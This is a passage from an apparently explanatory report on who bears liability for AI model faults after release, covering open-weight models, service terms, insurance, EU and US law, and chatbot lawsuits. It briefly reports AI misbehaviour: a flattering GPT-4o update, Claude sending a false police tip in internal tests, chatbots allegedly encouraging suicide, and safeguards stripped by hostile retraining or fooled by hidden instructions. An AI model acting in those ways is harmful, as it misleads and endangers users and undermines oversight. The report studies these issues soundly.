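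An open-weight model may end up inside a product that does not mention it. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, therefore had no customer to notify, although Airbnb could change or remove the model at any time.

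### What one copy reveals about the others

The law holds carmakers responsible for common defects even though they cannot inspect every car. This precedent weakens the objection that AI developers should have no duties after release because they cannot inspect every copy of a model.

A model developer has one advantage over a carmaker because unmodified copies of a model are identical. Tyres from the same factory differ slightly, so NHTSA had to collect and scan many of them. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can confirm that two copies of gpt-oss-20b contain exactly the same numbers. If the developer's copy recommends a dangerous dose in 3 out of 1,000 test conversations, other unmodified copies will do so at about the same rate under the same conditions. The developer therefore learns as much from running one copy 30,000 times as from running 30,000 copies once each.

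A developer can also test many modified copies. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $10 per version. Testing all 141 compressed versions of gpt-oss-20b would cost $1,410. Testing 170,000 Qwen derivatives would cost $1.7 million, but hardly anyone uses most of them. According to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads. If Qwen's derivatives follow the same pattern, Alibaba could spend $25,500 to test about 2,550 versions, which would cover nearly all of the downloads. This would still miss the versions that companies do not publish, such as Airbnb's.

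What the tests cannot reveal is the setting in which people use the model. The expected number of injuries from the wrong dose is roughly

n × p × h

where n is the number of times people ask about doses, p is the probability of a dangerous answer, and h is the probability that such an answer leads to an injury. Tests give the developer p, but n and h depend on the deployer. A poetry app may never get the question. A pharmacy's app that gets it 10,000 times a month will give about 30 dangerous answers at the rate above, and a pharmacist who checks them may catch nearly all. If another deployer lets the model order medicines by itself, h could be far higher.

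The developer can therefore reasonably be required to keep testing the weights it released, accept reports from outsiders, publish warnings and offer a corrected version for a stated period. A duty to read users' conversations, repair or withdraw every copy, or find the people who received a bad answer would be unworkable. A regulator that wants to know how many people a fault has injured will have to ask deployers.

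### Measures that remain after release

Most of the remaining measures work by persuading somebody else to act.

| Measure | Whom it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safety notice on the model's page | People who return to the page or read news about it | Users who downloaded the model once and never came back |
| Corrected version | Users who switch, and customers of hosting firms that switch | Fine-tuned versions, until their makers repeat the work |
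| Delisting by Hugging Face and other hosts | People who have not yet downloaded the model | Existing copies, and sites that refuse to cooperate |
| Licence terms, such as a duty to pass on warnings | Customers of companies that fear a lawsuit | Criminals, and users the developer cannot identify |
| Contact register | The people who downloaded from the developer | Everyone who got a copy from somebody else |
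| Tests before release | All later users | Faults nobody thought of, and safeguards that users remove |

Child seats and tyres offer a precedent for contact registers. In the United States, a new child seat comes with a postage-paid registration card, and a tyre dealer must register the sale or give the buyer a registration form. The maker can then write to the owner about a recall. But some buyers never send the card, and a family that gives away the seat rarely tells the maker. Hugging Face similarly lets developers require contact details before a download. This would probably work for a hospital's technical staff but less well for a hobbyist who types a false name, and it would miss people who download the model from Unsloth instead.

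A register could begin with the largest users. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with another House committee, reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. The developers presumably want money, but they also learn which companies to warn if a model has a problem.

Licence conditions are already common, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that licences with an acceptable-use policy are gaining share from those that permit any use. But to enforce a condition, the developer has to find the user and show that the user's model descends from its own. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make current marks undetectable. A mistaken match could also lead to a false accusation, which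 *modelDNA* treats as a worse error than missing a real match.

### How many users switch to a corrected version?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many users replace a faulty open-weight model with a corrected one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes only that developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt updates.

Indirect evidence suggests that many would be slow. Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked on Hugging Face in 2026, according to theCUBE Research. The likes went to new releases, but most downloads were of older, smaller models that companies had already built into their systems. Lambert and Brand find that Meta's Llama models still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives over a year in which Meta released little, so people were continuing to build on ageing models.

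Download figures can't show how quickly people switch to newer models, partly because the published counts conflict. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) count more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for just two Llama versions from 2024. Lambert and Brand, who filter out suspicious spikes in part of their data, count 476 million for the whole Llama family up to March 2026. Also, none of these older models had been replaced because of a dangerous fault, and people might switch faster after a serious warning.

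Even a small correction may not reach every copy of an open-weight model. In the weeks after the release of gpt-oss-20b, a contributor to OpenAI's repository proposed a fix to the chat template, the file that formats a conversation for the model. Software that fetches the latest files from OpenAI's page would pick up such a fix once OpenAI accepted it. But a compressed version of the model usually contains its own copy of the template, so its maker has to issue a new file and its users have to download it.

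Replacing a model inside a business takes longer. The House committees say it can take months, because a company that has adapted one model has to adapt and test another. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees also expect removing Chinese models from the American economy to take years and cost taxpayers billions. They base that forecast on Congress's $5 billion programme to replace Huawei's telephone network equipment. The comparison probably overstates the cost per user, since changing a model requires no work on phone masts. It may understate the difficulty of finding the copies, because companies rename models and build them into other products. The committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would also help with safety notices for models from any country.

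### Heavier duties before release

A developer has a stronger reason to find faults before release if it cannot correct the model afterward. Suppose a fault injures ten people a week. If the developer hosts the model and corrects it after a week, ten people are injured. If the model is open-weight and half of the remaining users switch to a corrected version every six months, about 375 people will eventually be injured. A pre-release test that catches the fault would therefore prevent over 37 times as many injuries in the open-weight model as in the hosted one.

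*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends opening access in stages and publishing detailed documentation with the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also concentrates on the period before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers who release weights must accept responsibility for safeguards as part of openness.

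Few developers report much of this work. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. For six of them, the developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when somebody deliberately retrains the model for harm, and no developer mentioned releasing a model in stages. Some developers may have done more than they wrote down.

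OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do, because existing ones came close to its performance on most tests. Comparing a model with those already available is a sensible way to measure the effect of one release. But if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, a series of small increases in dangerous capability could lead to a release that nobody would have approved at the start.

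Pre-release safeguards also have technical limits. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers can usually undo the best tamper-resistant training within several hundred steps of further training. An attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to undo even a defence that lasts thousands of steps. Removing whole scientific subjects from the training data works better, though the model may still answer questions about a dangerous subject that was removed if somebody gives it a textbook.

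A heavy testing duty would also burden universities and small companies most, and some of them would stop publishing weights. That would be a loss, because outside researchers can examine an open model in ways that a hosted one does not allow. The duty is easier to justify for the most capable models, whose developers can afford the tests.

### Responsibility for whoever controls the deployment

The opposing position is that responsibility should pass to the organisation that deploys the model. OpenAI leans this way in its model card, where it tells companies that they may need to add their own safeguards. A deployer chooses the tools and permissions, knows who the users are, and can switch the model off. In the case of Airbnb's Qwen assistant, Alibaba developed the model, but only Airbnb can do these things.

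The argument for passing all responsibility to the deployer is persuasive when a fault arises from how the model is deployed. If a company lets a model send payments without approval and a hidden instruction causes it to empty an account, the company could have prevented the loss by limiting the model's permissions. The argument is less persuasive for a fault in the weights, because a thousand small firms would each have to run tests that the developer could run once, and most would lack the skill. Passing on all responsibility also leaves victims unprotected when the deployer is a criminal, or a hobbyist who cannot pay compensation.

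The two positions are compatible if the developer is responsible for the weights and the deployer for the setting in which the model is used. Responsibility is harder to assign when someone has modified the model.

### Duties that grow with the modification

One proposal is to measure the change by the computing power it took. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties for the modification if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This test is simple to apply and spares small firms that adapt a model to their own documents. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, because a person can strip out a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the threshold amount.

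Another approach considers the effect of the change, such as whether it creates a new hazard, which is a test in the EU's liability directive. A firm that compresses a model would have to check that the compressed version still passes the developer's safety tests. A firm that fine-tunes a model for medical advice would be responsible for its medical answers, and someone who removes the safeguards would be responsible for what they used to prevent. The original developer would stay responsible for faults that modified versions inherit from its weights.

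Courts could often separate inherited faults from new ones by putting the same questions to the original model and the fine-tuned version. If the original recommends a dangerous dose in 3 out of 1,000 conversations and the fine-tuned version does so in 40, most of the problem came from the fine-tuning. If both do so in 40, the fault was there at release. The comparison requires the original weights, so a developer that withdraws a faulty model should keep a copy.

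## AI service terms and performance warranties

Developers and deployers can also decide by contract who pays for a fault. For hosted models, the developer usually writes the contract, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leave the cost of wrong answers mainly with the customer. They make firmer promises about other matters, such as uptime.

### What three developers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service and its outputs to business customers "as is". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) do the same for consumers outside Europe. Google disclaims all warranties on its cloud services as far as the law allows, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

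| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of outputs | No warranty | No warranty | No warranty |
| Limit on liability | Businesses: 12 months' fees. Consumers: 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Businesses: 12 months' fees | Consumers: a limit of at least $200 in one version of the terms |
| Uptime | 99.9% for some prepaid capacity | None in the commercial terms | 99.5% a month, or 95% for some models |
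| Copyright claims over outputs | Covers business customers | Covers paid business use | Covers paid use of listed services |
| Notice before retirement | Usually 6 months per model | 60 days per model | 12 months before ending a whole service |

Anthropic makes customers responsible for deciding when a person should review an output and requires them to tell their own users to check any facts. OpenAI forbids consumers from using an output about a person to make important decisions about that person, including medical and credit decisions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what its personal agents, called Dots, do on their behalf, including purchases.

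The liability limits are low compared with the harm a bad answer can cause. Someone who has paid OpenAI $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and a free user $100. Anthropic's limit covers negligence and strict product liability, and it applies even if the agreed remedies "fail of their essential purpose", a phrase from the American rule on failed remedies. Like the exclusion in the Crock-Pot terms, the limit may not hold for bodily injury, and it does not bind an injured person who never agreed to the terms.

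A comparison from ConductAtlas suggests that Google's consumer terms have at least two versions, probably for different regions. In one, Google offers the services "as is", while in the other it promises "reasonable skill and care". Even the more generous version falls well short of a promise that an answer will be right.

The closest thing to an ordinary product warranty was in OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation "in all material respects", but it declined to promise to correct defects. A customer could end the agreement if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and ConductAtlas quotes the same right from the version dated January 2026. The customer has five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide. It's doubtful whether the flattering GPT-4o update would have counted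 as such a reduction, since the model could still do everything it did before.

#### Uptime credits

Compliance with an uptime promise is easy to measure. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* counts the service as down when more than 5% of valid requests return a server error for at least five minutes in a row. If uptime falls below 99.5%, which allows 216 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, Google credits the customer with 10%, 25% or 50% of the month's bill.

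Suppose a pharmacy chain spends $2,000 a month on the model and the service is down for five hours. Uptime falls to 99.3%, and the chain gets a $200 credit if it claims within 30 days and sends its logs. If the model instead recommends wrong doses all month without an error message, uptime is 100% and the chain gets nothing. The chain also gets nothing if 4% of its requests fail throughout the month.

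OpenAI offers stronger guarantees to large customers. Its *Scale Tier for API Customers* promises 99.9% uptime and a minimum speed to companies that buy capacity in advance. One unit for GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day and must be bought for at least 30 days, which comes to $22,500. The tier covers only models released before GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the *Fast mode FAQ* states that OpenAI's faster paid service has no speed guarantee. Preview versions get even less protection. OpenAI excludes them from its copyright cover, and Google terms quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* exclude them from both copyright cover and uptime promises.

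#### Copyright indemnities

The developers are much more generous about copyright. If someone sues a paying business customer, claiming that an output infringes their copyright, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment, and its usual liability limit does not apply. According to Google Cloud, Google covers claims about both its training data and the outputs. In the April version of its list, Google Cloud (2026) limited the cover on its main AI platform to generally available models.

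OpenAI withholds this protection if the customer knew that the output probably infringed someone's rights, switched off a filter or modified the output. Google's exclusions include continued use after the rights holder has complained, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI also said that if its service seemed likely to infringe someone's rights, it would buy a licence, replace or modify the service, or, if neither was practical, end the contract and refund unused payments. These remedies are much like those a cooker maker provides for a defect, but OpenAI offered nothing comparable for a model that gives dangerous answers.

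#### Notice before a model is retired

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons. However, its schedule gives only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Anthropic has cut the notice it promises before retiring a model from at least six months, in an older version of its *Model Deprecations*, to 60 days in the current version. Claude Opus 3 got about six months' notice in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days in November 2026. For new models, Anthropic also gives the earliest date it expects to retire them, usually a year after release. By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires at least five years of support for most connected products. Anthropic has committed to keeping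 the weights of retired models, so experts could in principle still test an old model if a customer sued over its answers.

### Why developers promise uptime but not accuracy

George Priest, an American law professor, compared explanations of warranty terms in *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1981). An older theory held that sellers exploit buyers, who cannot negotiate and rarely read the terms. This fits some AI contracts quite well. Consumers who use OpenAI's services, for example, must take most disputes to arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days, and they may not join a class action. But if buyers' weak bargaining power were the whole explanation, one would expect large customers to get promises about accuracy. OpenAI's published offers to them cover capacity, uptime and speed rather than accuracy, though some companies may have negotiated more in private.

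Another theory treats a warranty as a signal of quality. If developers paid $2 for every wrong answer, the warranty would cost an average of 2 cents per answer for a model that errs 1% of the time and 6 cents for one that errs 3% of the time. The better developer could therefore offer a warranty that its rival could not afford to match. But error rates also depend on the questions. Customers with the hardest questions would choose the developer that paid for mistakes, which would raise its costs even if its model were the best.

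Priest's theory was that a warranty divides losses between maker and buyer according to who can prevent or insure each one more cheaply. A washing machine's warranty may exclude use in a launderette, for instance, because the owner, unlike the maker, knows how heavily the machine will be used. The theory explains much of the pattern in AI service terms. Only the developer can keep its servers running, and it knows far more than its customers about its training data. A deployer knows what a wrong answer would cost and where a person should check the model's work.

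The theory gives less support to consumer terms. Telling a parent to verify an answer about two medicines leaves the loss from a wrong answer with someone who can't easily prevent it and, in most cases, can't insure against it. The developer could at least test its model on common questions about medicines once for all users.

### When both sides can be careless

A full warranty may make the customer careless, even when the developer can prevent a loss. Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross analysed this problem in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (1985). In their model, a product's performance depends on both the maker's effort and the buyer's care, and neither can verify what the other did. The best warranty therefore usually covers only part of the loss.

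Suppose a deployer has a 6% chance each year of losing $50,000 through its model's mistakes. More testing by the developer and more checking by the deployer would each cut that chance by two percentage points. Each precaution costs $400 and prevents $1,000 of expected loss, so both are worthwhile. If the deployer bears all losses, it will check the outputs, but the developer has no direct financial reason to test. Under a full warranty, the developer will test, but the deployer will stop checking. If they share losses equally, each saves $500 by spending $400, so both take precautions and the chance falls to 2%.

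The copyright indemnities partly follow this logic, since the developer pays only if the customer behaved responsibly. Applying it to wrong answers would be harder. OpenAI can probably tell from its records whether a customer switched off a filter, but it cannot easily tell whether a pharmacist read an answer before passing it on.

### One defect and 1,000 losses

Now suppose a developer has 1,000 such customers, each with a 2% yearly chance of losing $50,000, and promises to compensate them in full. The expected cost is

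1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $1 million a year

If the failures are independent, about 20 customers will suffer a loss in most years, costing the developer about $1 million. In 99 years out of 100, no more than 31 customers will, and 31 losses would cost $1.55 million. The developer can therefore charge each customer around $1,500 and rarely lose money.

But customers of a hosted model share the same weights, so one fault may affect them all. In the extreme case, every customer suffers the loss in the same year, with a 2% chance each year, and otherwise none does. The expected cost is still $1 million, but the worst year costs $50 million. At $1,500 per customer, the developer would need more than 33 years of payments to cover it, and the fault could appear in the first year.

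An insurer could take on the risk, but it would have to keep money available for the bad year. If it sets aside about $45 million and investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost is $3.6 million a year on top of the expected losses. Each customer would then pay about $4,600. An insurer with many unrelated risks could charge less because it would not need a separate reserve for each. The saving would be small, however, if its other policies cover companies that use the same model.

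A liability limit protects the developer by leaving most of the loss with customers. If 1,000 customers each pay $6,000 a year for a model and lose $50,000 because of its errors, a limit of 12 months' fees reduces the developer's maximum liability from $50 million to $6 million. Each customer recovers at most $6,000, and probably less, because the developer never promised accurate outputs.

Real faults rarely harm every customer. A wrong painkiller dose, for example, does no harm in an app for lawyers. Quick correction also limits losses. Suppose a fault would cause 1,000 losses spread evenly over a year. If the developer removes it after five days, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, only about 14 losses occur, at a total cost of roughly $700,000. The developer's control over a hosted model therefore makes its faults easier to insure, if somebody notices them. For an open-weight model,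 the insurer would have to allow for years of further losses.

Correlated losses do not always prevent a developer from making a promise. All three developers cover copyright claims against their customers, even though a flaw in the training data could lead to claims against many customers at once. Rights holders can sue a developer directly, so the developer would face much of this risk anyway, and it can sometimes settle with them on behalf of all its customers.

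### Performance warranties and insurance

Some insurers back the promises about quality that developers leave out of their standard terms. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered such coverage since 2018 under the name aiSure. An AI company guarantees its customers a measurable result, such as detecting a certain share of fraudulent payments. If the model misses the target, Munich Re covers what the company owes under the guarantee. Its specialists examine the model and its test results beforehand to estimate how likely the model is to miss the target.

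Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering insurer-backed warranties in 2023 on AI products it had tested. In 2025 it added liability insurance underwritten at Lloyd's of London. Its example of a payout was for a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% when first deployed to 85% later. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard, AIUC-1, and audits against it.

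These companies have a reason to test carefully, because an insurer that overrates a model has to pay for its failures. But a warranty based on a test covers only what the test measures. If a chatbot is guaranteed to be 95% accurate and meets that rate, the guarantee pays nothing, even if a wrong answer injures somebody. The deployer needs liability insurance to cover the injury. None of the three companies seems to have published how many claims it has paid or refused, so outsiders cannot judge how the cover works in a dispute.

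Updates are also a problem for insurers. In *Product Liability Evolves Alongside Technology* (2026), a Leader's Edge article sponsored by the insurer Nationwide, Nationwide executive Ashley Moffatt explains that product liability policies typically treat a product as fixed once it is sold. But an AI developer may replace the model several times during a one-year policy. The insurer then has to retest each version, restrict cover to one version or accept a risk it has not examined.

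### Promises a developer could price today

Developers already price uptime, speed and notice periods. They could also promise a minimum accuracy on a narrow task where developer and customer can agree on the right answer. Suppose a company pays $2,000 a month to have a model read invoices. The developer promises 98% accuracy, and each month the two companies check the model's work on 1,000 randomly chosen invoices. If the model gets more than 20 of them wrong, the developer refunds $500.

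If the model's true accuracy is 99%, it will make about 10 errors in the sample. More than 20 errors would occur by chance only about once in 50 years, so the promise costs the developer less than a dollar a month. If an update cuts accuracy to 97%, the developer will owe the refund in about 29 months out of 30. The refund is only partial, as Cooper and Ross would recommend, so the customer still has a reason to check large invoices. Because the refund is capped at $500 per customer, the developer can afford to pay even if every customer claims in the same month.

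A developer could similarly promise to answer a report of a dangerous fault within two days, or to keep a particular version available for a year unless it proves unsafe. It could not sensibly promise that every answer from a general chatbot will be correct, because nobody can list the questions in advance or agree on all the answers. It also could not price unlimited compensation for the consequences of a wrong answer. A poetry app and a hospital may pay the same price per word, although an error in the hospital could cost millions. A promise that no hidden instruction will fool an AI agent would be just as hard to price, since attackers keep inventing new tricks and can use one that works on many customers at once.

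### Reserves for warranty costs

A manufacturer has to account for warranty claims before they arrive. Suppose it sells 10,000 cookers and expects 2% to come back, at a cost of $40 each. At the time of sale, it records an $8,000 expense and an equal liability, called a warranty reserve. It draws the reserve down as it replaces cookers, and if 3% come back, it has to add $4,000. American accounting rules require companies to publish the changes in their warranty reserves, so investors can sometimes see a quality problem developing.

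If AI developers promised to repair faults or compensate customers, they could set aside similar reserves, using their records of past claims to estimate the amount. Accountants would probably treat small credits for downtime or missed accuracy targets as reductions in revenue instead. Outsiders could learn from a growing reserve how much its models' mistakes cost the developer, which developers rarely publish now. The growing reserve would also give the finance department a reason to ask for better testing.

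The method works much less well for a common defect. American accounting rules generally require a company to record a loss only when it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. A $50 million loss with a 2% chance of occurring is not probable, so the developer would record no liability for it until somebody found the fault. Manufacturers have the same difficulty. Rolls-Royce could hardly have set aside money for the Trent 1000's faults before it knew of them.

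## Duties after release in AI statutes, bills and lawsuits

AI developers' contracts leave customers to bear most of the losses from wrong answers, but legislators have begun to add duties that a contract cannot remove. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed of these duties, although many do not apply yet.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The Act's fullest duties after release apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as sorting job applications or judging who should get a loan. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. A general chatbot usually fits neither category, so these duties do not cover a dangerous dose it recommends to a parent. They probably would cover the same error in software that hospitals buy to calculate doses.

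Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to have a plan for actively collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider uses this data, which may come from deployers or other sources, to check that the system still meets the EU AI Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

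The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out matching duties for deployers. They must monitor the system as its instructions direct, pass relevant information to the provider, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed puts people at risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

These reports can replace inspecting each copy. Suppose a provider sells software for sorting job applications to 500 employers, who run it on their own servers. An update makes it reject nurses who trained abroad, and each employer notices about one strange rejection a month. If only one employer in five reports them, the provider still receives about 100 similar reports a month. It can then reproduce the fault on its own copy and be fairly sure that every other installation of that version has it too.

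The employer has the same role as the car dealer in a warranty claim, but nobody pays the employer for a report, and the report may reveal that the employer has been rejecting people unlawfully. If a nurse complains after eight months, the employer may also have deleted the logs.

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has "reason to consider" that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and deployers. A provider cannot disable software on a server it has no access to, so in that case the deployer's duty to stop using the system matters more. American courts have refused to create a similar duty to recall.

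Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of an incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. If its investigation would alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, it must tell the authorities first. It does not need their approval, so this need not delay an urgent fix. Such notice could also prevent the difficulty that Tesla's frequent updates caused NHTSA.

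#### The new dates

These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties in Articles 20 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a chapter that has applied since August 2026, but they can have little effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

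Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider therefore has some reason to sell a system early and avoid changing it much afterwards. A small safety fix would presumably not count as a significant change, but a cautious lawyer might advise against a thorough redesign.

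When one company makes both an AI model and the system built on it, the European Union has generally moved enforcement to the Commission's AI Office. The Office can inspect the company, order corrections and impose fines. The fines go to the EU's budget, so an injured person has to seek compensation under liability law.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act also regulates the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes a copy of *Article 55*, which lists the duties that providers of such models have had since August 2025. They must test their models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft and attack. They must also track serious incidents and report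 them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives these companies a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits them to continuous monitoring after release and to a deeper risk assessment if the monitoring or an incident gives reason for one. The lead drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

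The Code's drafters recognised that information about an incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of it, so companies that sign the Code are expected to keep records before anything goes wrong. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though a victim's lawyer would certainly want to read the report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, says it remains to be seen whether this provision will hold in practice.

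Article 55 does not mention withdrawal or recall. Its duty to reduce systemic risks might require a withdrawal in an extreme case, but it is unlikely to require a provider to correct an ordinary fault that harms a few users.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

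Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer's reports are complete, as NHTSA long failed to do with carmakers' reports.

These laws are mainly about catastrophes. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that one way to reach it is for a model to do, without meaningful human oversight, what would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. A developer would not normally have to report GPT-4o's flattery or a child's death from a wrong dose.

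None of the three laws appears to require a developer to fix a faulty model or compensate anyone. California comes closest to imposing a duty to fix, because it can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking a promise in the developer's own framework. That possible fine gives a cautious developer a reason to promise little.

### Bills that would make a model a product

Product liability would give injured people the compensation that these state laws don't provide. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products. Injured people could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. State and federal authorities could sue too.

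The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a July 2026 model bill that any state could adopt, is more specific about what happens after release. The bill would classify a frontier model as a product even if people use it over a network. It would also treat harmful outputs as the product of the model, which would weaken the defence that information is not a product.

The bill would leave courts to decide under existing law whether a model is defective, but would require them to consider whether, after release, the developer monitored the model, accepted reports of harm, and corrected or withdrew it in time. It would not order developers to send updates, but failing to send one would count against the developer in court. Contract terms that limit claims would be void, including a cap on liability at 12 months' fees.

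The bill would also require a developer to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years. If the developer failed to produce these records, the court could infer that they would have counted against it. These rules would make it riskier to avoid collecting evidence, but they are hard to reconcile with deleting private conversations quickly. The bill does not specify how much of a conversation a log should contain.

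The bill is particularly strict on developers of open-weight models. The original developer escapes liability for someone else's modification only if it proves that the modification was unforeseeable and caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not qualify as unforeseeable, and neither does any change the developer should have known the release would enable. OpenAI would probably remain liable for versions of gpt-oss that attackers had retrained to stop refusing harmful requests, if those versions were defective and caused harm. Developers would have a strong reason to test what hostile retraining can do, and perhaps a reason to stop publishing weights.

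The EU's new product liability directive already treats software as a product, so the dispute in Europe is about the harms it leaves out, such as discrimination and purely financial loss. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to revive such rules. The argument for reviving them is that a person who loses money through an AI agent's mistake may otherwise have to prove fault without access to the developer's records. The argument against is that companies are still adapting to the AI Act and the new directive, and nobody yet knows how well those laws will work.

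### Chatbot cases in American courts

American judges have had to consider the question without such legislation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the ruling does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeal court is unlikely to review the ruling.

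The judge's distinction works for a flaw such as a missing age check, which is clearly a matter of design. An answer that gives the wrong dose is harder to classify, because the harm comes from the answer's content.

Ramakrishnan considers it unsettled whether AI models and other software are products. In 2025 a Missouri appeal court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a California state judge held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue.

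Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides and killings. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that ChatGPT encouraged a teenage boy's suicide, and that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions, so these cases may depend largely on what testing and monitoring a court considers reasonable.

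Even if courts treat AI models as products, product liability applies only to what a company sells or distributes. It would not cover serious harm a model did during a developer's internal tests, like those in which Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Negligence law has no such limit, but the victim has to prove the developer was careless, and few outside experts know enough to help. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging suicide, judges should let a jury infer carelessness without further proof.

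### Liability and the incentive not to look

Lawsuits may also discourage developers from looking for faults, which is Ramakrishnan's main reason for not relying on them alone. A developer that investigates its model produces evidence that victims can use to prove that the model caused their injuries and that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Other industries have the same problem, but regulators require many of their companies to test products and report hazards. AI developers have few such obligations, and governments depend heavily on them to discover their models' dangers.

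An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive can be. A developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model has a certain fault. If it does, the fault has already caused €30 million of harm and will cause another €50 million unless someone corrects it. An investigation costs €1 million, would certainly find the fault, and would let the earlier victims prove their claims. Ignoring the cost of the correction, the expected cost of investigating is

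€1 million + 0.2 × €30 million = €7 million

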